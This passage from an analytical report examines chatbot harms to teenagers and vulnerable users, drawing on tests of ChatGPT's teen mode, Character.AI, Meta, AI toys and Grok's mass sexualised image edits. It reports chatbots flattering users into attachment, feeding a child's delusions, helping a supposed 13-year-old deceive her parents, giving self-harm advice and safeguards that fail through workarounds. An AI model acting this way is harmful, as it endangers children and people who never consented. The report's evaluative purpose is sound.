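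Those adolescents read a conversation instead of having one, so the experiment measured a first impression. Trials of how attachment grows over weeks have mostly been done with adults. Kirk and colleagues, who found that warmer chatbots left people sadder at parting, recruited nobody under 18. Surveys show that lonely children use AI more. In Common Sense Media's survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. As with adults, loneliness may lead to AI use rather than result from it.

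The third reason is that children are less able to get help. A 13-year-old usually can't book a doctor's appointment or drive to a friend's house, and the adult who controls these things may be part of the problem. Many children also don't tell an adult when something goes wrong. Common Sense Media found that 17% of children who had used chatbots had seen one produce something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of this group had told a trusted adult.

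But children have protection that many adults lack. Parents can notice that a child has stopped sleeping, take the phone away and insist that the child see a doctor. An adult who lives alone and becomes deluded may have nobody to do this. So it isn't obvious that children as a group get help later than adults do, and the surveys don't compare the two groups.

Researchers could compare the risks directly by running the same trial with teenagers and adults. As with delusions, the ethical trial would test a safeguard by giving some participants a chatbot with stricter limits than the one they already use. If the limits helped the teenagers more, that would be good evidence that the ordinary product puts them at greater risk than adults.

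### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

Research on children so far consists mainly of tests of what chatbots write to them. The most informative is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm. The institute had just finished a round of tests on teen accounts when, on 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a mode also called ChatGPT for Teens. The mode is a set of prompts, filters and features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts known or suspected to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute repeated its tests in the new mode, and the report gives results for more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each round.

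The mental health tests used 390 different prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Three child psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of these called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts contained each kind of help.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any outside resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
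| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Encouragement to speak to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The Institute wanted at least 95% of replies to include an outside resource. ChatGPT's share was 77% before the launch and 74% afterwards, a drop of only about six prompts, which could be chance. The drop in replies naming a hotline was about 20 prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance, and the change varied widely by topic. For depression, the share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, though the share with any outside resource stayed at 88%.

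ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Nearly every earlier reply to the 201 prompts had included one, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% of the later replies did. Replies became about half as long, which the Institute welcomed, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

The clinicians judged many of ChatGPT's replies sound, and some better than before. It generally withheld information about methods of self-harm, refused to help with extreme dieting and repeatedly urged teenagers to tell a parent. The Institute still rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, because failing to reliably detect severe crises is enough for that rating under its rules. ChatGPT's main fault in this test was failing to send teenagers to somebody who could help, but a reader who sees only the rating could easily think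 it had given them dangerous instructions.

The new mode barely changed how friendly ChatGPT was. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should not suggest to minors that it has personal feelings. The Institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and similar subjects, and got nearly the same replies in both rounds. ChatGPT said it had a favourite colour and agreed to talk all night. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when the worrying relationship was with another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the relationship was with ChatGPT.

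OpenAI has also promised more frequent break reminders for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT. The testers saw two reminders across nearly 2,000 prompts in the new mode.

### The dispute over parental alerts and age

A parent who links their account to their child's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk. The Institute set up more than a dozen new pairs of linked accounts and had testers, posing as teenagers in crisis, write explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No alerts arrived. Four alerts did arrive on older accounts that testers had used for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the relevant messages and the other three days after. The two that came after the launch arrived within an hour.

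The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and updated its help page to say so. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before the controls were active. The Institute checked and found that some of its account pairs had been linked for more than three hours, but it doesn't say how many.

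OpenAI's explanation weakens the Institute's conclusion, because the older accounts had longer histories and had also been linked for longer, and either could account for the alerts. It doesn't explain why there were no alerts for the new accounts that had been linked for long enough. A test could distinguish between the two explanations by linking accounts a week in advance and using them only for homework until the crisis.

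The two sides also disagree about age prediction, the system that is supposed to move children who have registered as adults into the teen mode. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, writing about puberty and middle school. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but never switched modes. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the system never works, but it does show that a child can spend a week without the full teen protections after stating their age.

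OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data show an increase in crisis hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both findings could be true if, for instance, more teenagers wrote about suicide that autumn. ChatGPT could then have displayed more hotlines in total while including them in a smaller share of its replies.

The Institute acknowledges that the two rounds of its comparison took place weeks apart and that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between, so the teen mode may not be responsible for the differences. The Institute also didn't calculate how often its scorers agreed with each other. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, as ABC News points out, but it is hard to see how OpenAI's money would have led to such a harsh rating.

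### Other tests with simulated teenagers

In August 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, created three imaginary 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes how ChatGPT gave one of them advice on self-harm within two minutes. The researchers then repeated their questions on a larger scale. According to PBS, they classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, and ChatGPT typically gave a warning but then supplied the dangerous material anyway.

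CCDH published its follow-up, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026, and Newsroom America summarised it in *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). CCDH judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and simple workarounds raised this to 82%. ChatGPT also wrote a farewell letter for a 13-year-old. In almost all cases, parents received no alert.

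The article doesn't give the number of responses or CCDH's definition of harm, and it includes no reply from OpenAI, so the 41% deserves less weight than the Institute's figures. A fall from more than half to 41% also doesn't show that ChatGPT improved, unless the questions were the same. The two groups agree about the alerts but disagree about content. CCDH says that ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm, but the Institute says it generally didn't. The two reports appeared less than two months apart, so the difference probably comes more from how the testers asked than from changes to ChatGPT.

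Other chatbots have similar problems. In November 2025 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where these existed, and found that the chatbots missed warning signs of conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. Meta told Education Week (2025) that the test came before important updates to its teen protections. Companies can nearly always say this, because they change their products faster than outsiders can publish. Their answer would be better if they also published their own test results from before and after the changes.

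### Romance and sex

For adult users, consent separates wanted sexual role-play from abuse. Children can't consent, so a chatbot that has a sexual conversation with a 13-year-old has failed even if the child started it.

Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, looked for harmful conversations on Character.AI in 2025. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children and spent 50 hours talking to 50 of the app's characters. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 interactions. In these, characters presented as adults flirted with the supposed child, simulated sexual acts or suggested keeping the relationship secret from parents. Another 173 interactions involved emotional manipulation.

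The researchers chose the characters and helped steer the conversations, so a typical child wouldn't have received harmful messages at that rate. But the accounts were registered to minors, so Character.AI had the information it needed to prevent sexual role-play. It has since stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s.

Meta's own written rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, Reuters reported in August 2025. The rules were in an internal document of more than 200 pages that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, calling them mistaken and inconsistent with its policies.

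Written rules set the target for training, so a model that flirted with a child within these limits would have met that target, which is different from a filter failing to block something. An outside tester could have found the behaviour but wouldn't have known that the rules permitted it.

Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and to avoid romantic conversations with them. It also restricted which characters teenagers could use. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend their access to all AI characters until a new version was ready.

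ChatGPT did much better on this point in the Institute's tests, refusing every prompt for romantic or sexual role-play both before and after the launch of the teen mode. The filter was less successful when a tester wrote as though a relationship already existed. ChatGPT answered the question "Are you cheating on me?" in the role of a partner.

Conversations can endanger children without containing anything explicit. Park and colleagues recount a 2023 test of My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. A researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl asked for help with a secret trip to meet a 31-year-old man, and the chatbot helped her plan it and deceive her parents. A filter that looks for sexual words would miss this conversation, because detecting the danger requires connecting the two ages and the secrecy.

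### Talking toys

AI toys bring the same language models to children who are too young to read. Tests of these toys are few and small. For its November 2025 report *Trouble in Toyland*, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, talked to a handful of them. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told testers where to find dangerous household objects such as knives and matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail. The toys' safeguards tended to weaken as sessions grew longer, as those of ChatGPT and Bing had. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a time. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page lists AI toys as an unacceptable risk.

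The testers were adults, and a four-year-old is unlikely to ask a teddy bear about sexual practices. A small child asking where to find matches is a more realistic worry. Young children also seem the most likely to believe that the bear is alive and fond of them. Children have always had feelings for toys, even ones that couldn't talk, and these tests of what toys say can't show whether believing the bear is alive and fond of them does any harm.

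### A 13-year-old with psychosis

Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department in Britain. She had spent a week with a cold, not sleeping at all and behaving strangely. She heard the voices of ancestors and politicians and had delusions of grandeur.

When her parents took her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. It had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, which it couldn't have known. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it, and that it was "like a replacement friend". Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of intensive home treatment, which included an antipsychotic. About two months after first arriving at the hospital, she became depressed,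 and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

The chatbot was one of many possible causes. She had a history of anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and relatives with mood disorders. She was lonely, had been bullied, had suffered romantic rejections and was under pressure at school. She probably also had a viral infection, and she was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Bipolar disorder sometimes begins at this age in children who have never used a chatbot. Aquilina therefore presents chatbots as a risk that acts in combination with others and may start an illness or keep it going.

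The chatbot in this case fed a child's grandiose ideas and took up hours when she should have been asleep, and sleep loss can bring on mania in people prone to it. The case shows that a chatbot could contribute to mania, but not how often this happens or whether she would have stayed well without it. Some young chatbot users would become manic every year even if chatbots had no effect, and the chatbot would have agreed with some of them. The same problem arises with suicides among ChatGPT's users.

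Her case also bears on whether children find it harder to get help. The conversations went on for three months before her parents discovered them, but once she was visibly ill, they got her to a hospital within about a week.

### Do real children ask these things?

Companies and sceptics can object that the simulated children in these tests ask for things that real children seldom ask for. Adults wrote the prompts, often to find faults. Some researchers acknowledge this limitation. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child safety experts judged chatbots' replies to 12 invented messages. The paper treats the messages as starting points for discussion, not as a sample of what young people write.

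*SAFE-Teen* (2026) used 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots, all based on 106 scenarios involving immediate danger, unsafe medical advice or unhealthy reliance on the chatbot. Because the conversations were simulated from these scenarios, even a test this large can't show how many teenagers ever face such situations.

Real conversations would be better evidence, but studies have collected very few of them. *YouthSafe* (2025) collected 344 conversations from 15 young people, 11 of them under 18. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used 253 Character.AI logs from 11 people aged 13 to 21. If one teenager in a hundred had a dangerous exchange, a random group of 15 would have an 86% chance of including none of them. The *YouthSafe* group also wasn't random, since its members had agreed to go through their chat histories with a researcher, which a teenager with something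 to hide would be less likely to do.

The best available evidence comes from surveys, which suggest that the tests cover a realistic subject. In 2023 one in five American high-school students told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. At least one teenager in eight turns to chatbots for emotional support, so many of them must have written to one about such thoughts. Children's reports of messages that weren't OK also suggest that the tests are realistic, although those messages may have contained anything from a swear word to a sexual proposition.

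The objection is right about what the percentages mean. The Institute's 26% is the share of replies that gave no outside resource when the prompt called for one. Estimating how many children this affects also requires knowing how often they write such messages. In the United States, 2.5 million teenagers seek emotional support from chatbots. If one in 50 of them (an invented figure) wrote one such message in a given year, and all chatbots performed as ChatGPT did, 50,000 would write one and about 13,000 would get no outside resource. Most of those 13,000 would probably come to no harm, but some might have accepted help if the chatbot had pointed them to it.

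The tests could also be too easy. The Institute's invented teenagers were explicit from their first few messages, but real teenagers may hint, joke or change the subject. A chatbot that misses a plain statement is likely to miss a hint. OpenAI can see how real teenagers write, and could settle much of its dispute with the Institute by publishing the share of teenagers' crisis messages that received a referral before and after the launch.

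## How harm changes when millions use the same system

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so a problem that affects one user in a thousand affects more than a million people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who show possible signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The last column of the table applies those rates to the current number of users.

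| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

One person can show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. In the row on suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

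The rates date from October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated totals of 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million. The larger totals in the table assume the rates have stayed the same, which is doubtful. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people now use ChatGPT more often, and its users have become more global and diverse. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. Someone who asks for advice every day has more chances to mention despair than someone who asks once a week, so the weekly rates could rise even if nobody felt worse.

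Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated figures within a year. OpenAI doesn't appear to have done so for its users as a whole, although Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, mentions a first report on teenagers' use.

These are numbers of people in difficulty, and ChatGPT may have harmed, helped or made no difference to any of them. Platformer cites a survey finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so we would expect many users to write about it. Unlike suicidal thoughts, attachment to ChatGPT can't occur without using it, but a sign of attachment doesn't show that the person is worse off.

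A weekly rate also can't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.8 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.8 million. If they were different people every week, it would be 52 times as many, or about 94 million. The true figure must be between these two.

### Why rare problems are hard to detect

Suppose a classifier looks for signs of psychosis or mania and is right 99% of the time, both for people who show them and for people who don't. If 0.07% of users show these signs, a million users would include 700 who do and 999,300 who don't. The classifier would correctly flag 693 of the first group and wrongly flag 9,993 of the second. Only 693 of its 10,686 flags, or 6.5%, would be right.

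The classifier would have flagged 1.07% of users, about 15 times the true rate. A researcher could correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms, but would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it were 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.17% of users, more than twice the true rate in the example. If it were 1.1%, the estimate would be below zero.

OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, and warns that small differences in method can change its figures a lot. Its real tools must produce far fewer false alarms than the classifier in the example, because if they flagged 0.07% of users, the false alarms can't have exceeded that share. But half of those flags could be wrong, which would make the estimate too high, or the tools could be missing half of the real cases, which would make it too low. If both were true, the errors would cancel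 out. OpenAI did not publish either error rate with its estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimates are too high or too low.

False alarms also limit what a company can do about a flag. The classifier in the example, applied to 1.2 billion users, would produce about 830,000 correct flags a week and 12 million false ones. Spending five minutes checking each flag would take about 27,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages.

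Whether a false alarm is acceptable depends on how the company responds to it. A novelist who sees an unnecessary hotline number loses a few seconds. If the company called the police about every flag, officers would visit 14 people who didn't need them for each one who showed signs, and some of those visits would frighten or endanger people. A detector can therefore be much less accurate if it only triggers a gentle change in the chatbot's replies than if it triggers an emergency call.

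A second check would help. If another classifier, also right 99% of the time, checked everyone the first had flagged, about 87% of the remaining flags would be right. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the second would probably also flag a page of a novel that the first had wrongly flagged.

The classifier would also miss 8,400 people a week. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* points out that the public doesn't know how often OpenAI's systems fail to alert parents when they should. Parents who rely on the alerts may assume that their child is fine if they don't receive one.

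### When everyone shares the same fault

More users mean both more harm and more help. If a chatbot helps a thousand people for every one it injures, the ratio could be the same with a million users or a billion. Scale changes the balance only if it increases harm and help at different rates.

Sharing one model changes harm most clearly through correlated failure, in which the same fault appears for many users at once. Suppose that a thousand independent services each have 1.2 million users and a 1% chance of developing a dangerous fault in a given year. About ten services would go wrong in a typical year, exposing 12 million people. If a single service with the same 1% chance had all 1.2 billion users, all of them would be exposed about once a century, and none in most years. Both cases average 12 million people a year, but crisis lines and hospitals could prepare much more easily for a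 steady number than for a sudden surge.

When many people use the same model, it is also harder to get an independent second opinion. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's advice might ask a friend, who might then ask ChatGPT. Even another company's chatbot may make the same mistake, since many of the models in Huang and colleagues' test failed in the same ways.

Single faults have reached many people quickly, as when an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users reached ChatGPT's users over two days in April 2025. There is little evidence so far that such a fault has caused a wave of injuries. Researchers could look for one by checking whether psychiatric emergencies among users rise after a bad update and fall after its withdrawal. The fault would affect users differently, because a model's replies also depend on what each person writes and what the product remembers about them.

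### Conversations that nobody else sees

A teacher who gives dangerous advice to a class has many witnesses. A chatbot can give the same advice to a million people in separate conversations, and each may think it happened only to them. The company that runs the chatbot can see the pattern if it looks, but relatives and doctors usually can't.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. She didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but they thought her job search was the cause.

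Her case shows that a chatbot can hold information that might have led someone to step in. She might not have told anyone even if she had never used ChatGPT, since people hid suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed. But unlike a diary, a chatbot can suggest calling a friend. Nobody knows how often chatbots replace conversations with people who could have helped, or how often people tell them thoughts they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

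### Vulnerable users in the longest conversations

A limit that works in 99% of conversations may still fail many of the people who need it most. For example, a system might have a million users, of whom 1,000 are vulnerable, and a limit that fails only in very long conversations, which 10,000 of the users have. If vulnerable people were spread evenly among the users, the limit would fail for ten of them. If half of them had very long conversations, it would fail for 500, though the overall failure rate would still be 1%.

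The evidence suggests some clustering of this kind. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for distorted beliefs and decisions when Claude's users were vulnerable. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study of harmful chats exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages each with chatbots. But they were not typical users, and two unusually long logs raise the average. A crisis may also make people talk for longer, so the long conversations may not have caused their vulnerability. A breakdown of ordinary users by both vulnerability and conversation length is still missing, though the companies could produce one from their own records.

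Clustering would at least make detection easier. If 5% of people in very long conversations showed signs of psychosis or mania, about 84% of the 99% classifier's flags there would be correct, compared with 6.5% across all users. A company with few reviewers would benefit from starting with those conversations. OpenAI says its newer models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations it chose because they were likely to go wrong.

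### What a company earns from attention

A small change in how long people spend on a product matters more to a company with many users. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users spent ten more seconds on it every week, the total would be more than 3 million extra hours. A company can easily detect such a change by giving two versions of its product to a million people each. It automatically records the extra seconds, but not whether those people slept less or saw fewer friends. It may therefore keep a version that makes people slightly worse off without learning of the harm.

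People seem to reward some harmful chatbot behaviour. Platformer describes a Stanford study in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed personal situations with chatbots. Those who got flattering replies felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it for advice. The researchers called the resulting incentives "perverse". Sharma and colleagues likewise found above-average ratings for conversations that could distort a user's judgement.

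This is evidence that companies face a temptation, but it doesn't show that they give in to it. Platformer argues that OpenAI will try to reduce unhealthy attachment in a few distressed users while making everyone else more dependent on its products for work and entertainment. The column discloses that its writer's boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor. But people also return to products because they find them useful, and a company with a billion customers has a reputation to lose. Only the company's internal records could show whether it put increasing dependence or protecting its reputation first when the two conflicted.

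### The images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of how one weak limit can cause widespread harm. In December 2025 xAI gave all users of X, the social network it owned, a feature for creating and editing images. Anyone could tag Grok in a reply to another person's photograph and ask for changes, and Grok would post the result publicly. It often complied with requests to undress the person in the picture.

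On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) used a random sample to estimate how many sexualised images Grok had produced on X. The Decoder reports the CCDH's figures in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed an earlier set of images for the research group AI Forensics.

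| Who counted | Images examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 12,995 were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis |

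CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children. CCDH also counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs, or establish whether anyone had consented. Three million is therefore not the number of people whom Grok undressed against their will, since some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of people who don't exist.

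CCDH found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, and from these it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the estimate is based on only 101 images, the real total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. Judging a stranger's age from a picture adds further error.

Bouchaud found public figures in only 6% of the images, so most of the people in them were probably not famous. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 97.5% of the replies were under somebody else's post. This shows how routinely people used Grok on other people's posts, but it isn't a rate of abuse, because at least a quarter of all the posts asked for an image and the rest included ordinary questions. Grok also complied when strangers asked it to sexualise pictures that some teenagers had shared of themselves.

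People can be harmed by Grok without using it. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) cites company filings that put the combined monthly users of X and Grok at about 550 million, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. Roughly four in five didn't use those features, but anyone who posted a photograph could end up in one of Grok's images. Break reminders and limits on conversation length wouldn't help them, and closing a chat window wouldn't stop strangers from sharing the picture. One woman quoted by Conger and colleagues wrote "Immediately delete this" under such an image of herself.

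A sexualised picture of a real woman can humiliate her as soon as other people see it. Like abusive messages, it can do harm without changing what anybody believes.

Tools for making such pictures existed before Grok, and Marsh warns in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. Some users would probably have found another tool. But Grok was free, required no skill and was already part of a large social network. Conger and colleagues report that one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 at its peak in 2023. Videos and bikini pictures aren't equivalent, but that forum took years to collect fewer items than Grok was producing in a day.

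### What the company changed, and what two states allege

On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image features on its network to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Virginia later argued that this left the abuse in place and "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January, X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok's account there to put real people into revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok would also block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

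Conger and colleagues found that under the new limits, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the app could still undress real people. The outside estimates were possible only because Grok had posted its images in public, so nobody could make a similar count for the app.

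Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and 35 American attorneys general demanded further action from xAI. One analysis found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a single day, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over deepfake images of herself (Delouya and Gold, *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*). Baltimore filed a consumer-protection case in March (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026).

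Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, by which time xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a SpaceX subsidiary. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the company left out standard safeguards to attract users and advertised a "spicy mode" for nudity. Virginia says Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. If so, the fault lay partly in the company's instructions, which the model was following.

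Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, adequate filters on requests and images, and effective monitoring of how users got around the rules. The state also notes that reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reports cover more than Grok's images and a company that searches harder will report more. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), the Oregon justice department's announcement of the suit, also accuses the companies of promoting both X and Grok as safe.

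The company replied that the people responsible had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It says it acted promptly and that classifiers now screen every request and image. Some users did trade ways around the limits, as Virginia itself alleges. But in Bouchaud's examples, Grok complied with plainly worded requests, so those users had little to circumvent. A company that lets strangers edit each other's photographs could also have foreseen what some of them would ask for.

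Both states are suing under consumer-protection laws and accuse the companies of misleading the public about safety, so much of the dispute will be about what the companies said and knew. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. If a court found, hypothetically, 100,000 such violations, the penalty would be $250 million. No court has ruled on the allegations. Rankin notes that the suits also rely heavily on news reports, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the estimates.

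The episode also suggests how popular a harmful feature can be. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Other events that week may have contributed to the record, but a company that looked only at engagement would have concluded that it was doing very well.

### One repair for everyone

Centralisation spreads a fault, but it also lets one company fix it. If 10,000 counsellors had the same bad habit, somebody would have to find and retrain each of them. A chatbot's maker can change the model once, and everyone who uses the app then gets the new version.

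OpenAI did something like this in October 2025. It worked with more than 170 clinicians, updated GPT-5, and then estimated that replies falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations had dropped by 65% to 80% since August. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. The company chose the standards and made the larger estimate itself, and the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Still, even a modest improvement matters at this scale. If one in ten of the 1.8 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week had been getting a bad reply, a 65% reduction would spare 117,000 people a week.

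Scale also helps a company notice rare problems. A fault that affects one user in a million probably wouldn't appear in a trial of 1,000 people, but it would affect 1,200 people among 1.2 billion users. The company could study those cases and build tests from them. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* says the company is developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which might reveal some faults before any user encounters them.

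Benefits multiply in the same way. If a referral led one in a hundred of those 1.8 million people to call a friend or a crisis line, that would be 18,000 calls a week. Few human services could reach so many people while they were writing about their despair.

### When scale helps and when it hurts

The number of people a fault harms depends on how many encounter it each day and how long it lasts. In the earlier example, a bad year for the shared service exposed 1.2 billion users to the fault, 100 times as many as the ten faulty small services did. The shared service would do no more damage than the small ones only if its maker fixed the fault 100 times as fast, for instance in five days instead of 500. Over many years, the shared service could still do less harm on average, because it would rarely have the fault and its maker might fix it sooner, but its worst year would be much worse.

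Fixing the system centrally therefore works best against faults that many people can see, that embarrass the company and that do little permanent damage. GPT-4o's excessive flattery was such a fault for most users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A companion app that slowly makes lonely people more dependent is the opposite case. Its users may like it, their families can't see the conversations, and the company earns more the longer the fault lasts. In that case, the number of users is likely to matter more than the company's ability to fix the problem.

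Grok's images were visible within days, and X reduced their number almost as quickly. But fixing the system doesn't remove copies that people have already saved. Silverman reports that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH had identified were still publicly accessible at least a week later. When harm is irreversible, as it also is with suicide, even a fast repair comes too late for the first people affected.

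When anyone can download a model's weights, every copy has the same faults. Releasing a corrected version doesn't repair the copies already downloaded, because nobody can recall them.

Finally, a total of benefits and harms may not show who receives each. A user who usually gets good advice from a chatbot may reasonably accept a small risk of bad advice. The women whose photographs Grok altered had not accepted any such trade-off, and many of them got no benefit from Grok.

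## Whether limits reduce harm, and what they cost

If missing limits cause harm, adding them should change what chatbots write, and fewer people should then be injured. Researchers can test the first effect by sending the same messages to an old model and a new one. They would have to follow users over time to test the second.

### OpenAI's before-and-after tests

For its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies to people in distress and used them in training. It then scored the old and new versions against the guides on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of distress. OpenAI also estimated how much less often the model failed in real use, and asked clinicians to compare the new model with GPT-4o.

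| Kind of conversation | Replies that met the standard, before and after | Fall in failures on this test | Estimated fall in real use | Fall found by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% → 97% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every row. Their figures needn't match OpenAI's, because they used a different baseline from OpenAI, which compared the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. But OpenAI's scoring guides had also shaped the training. A model trained towards a standard should do well when software applies that standard, and clinicians may notice faults that the standard leaves out.

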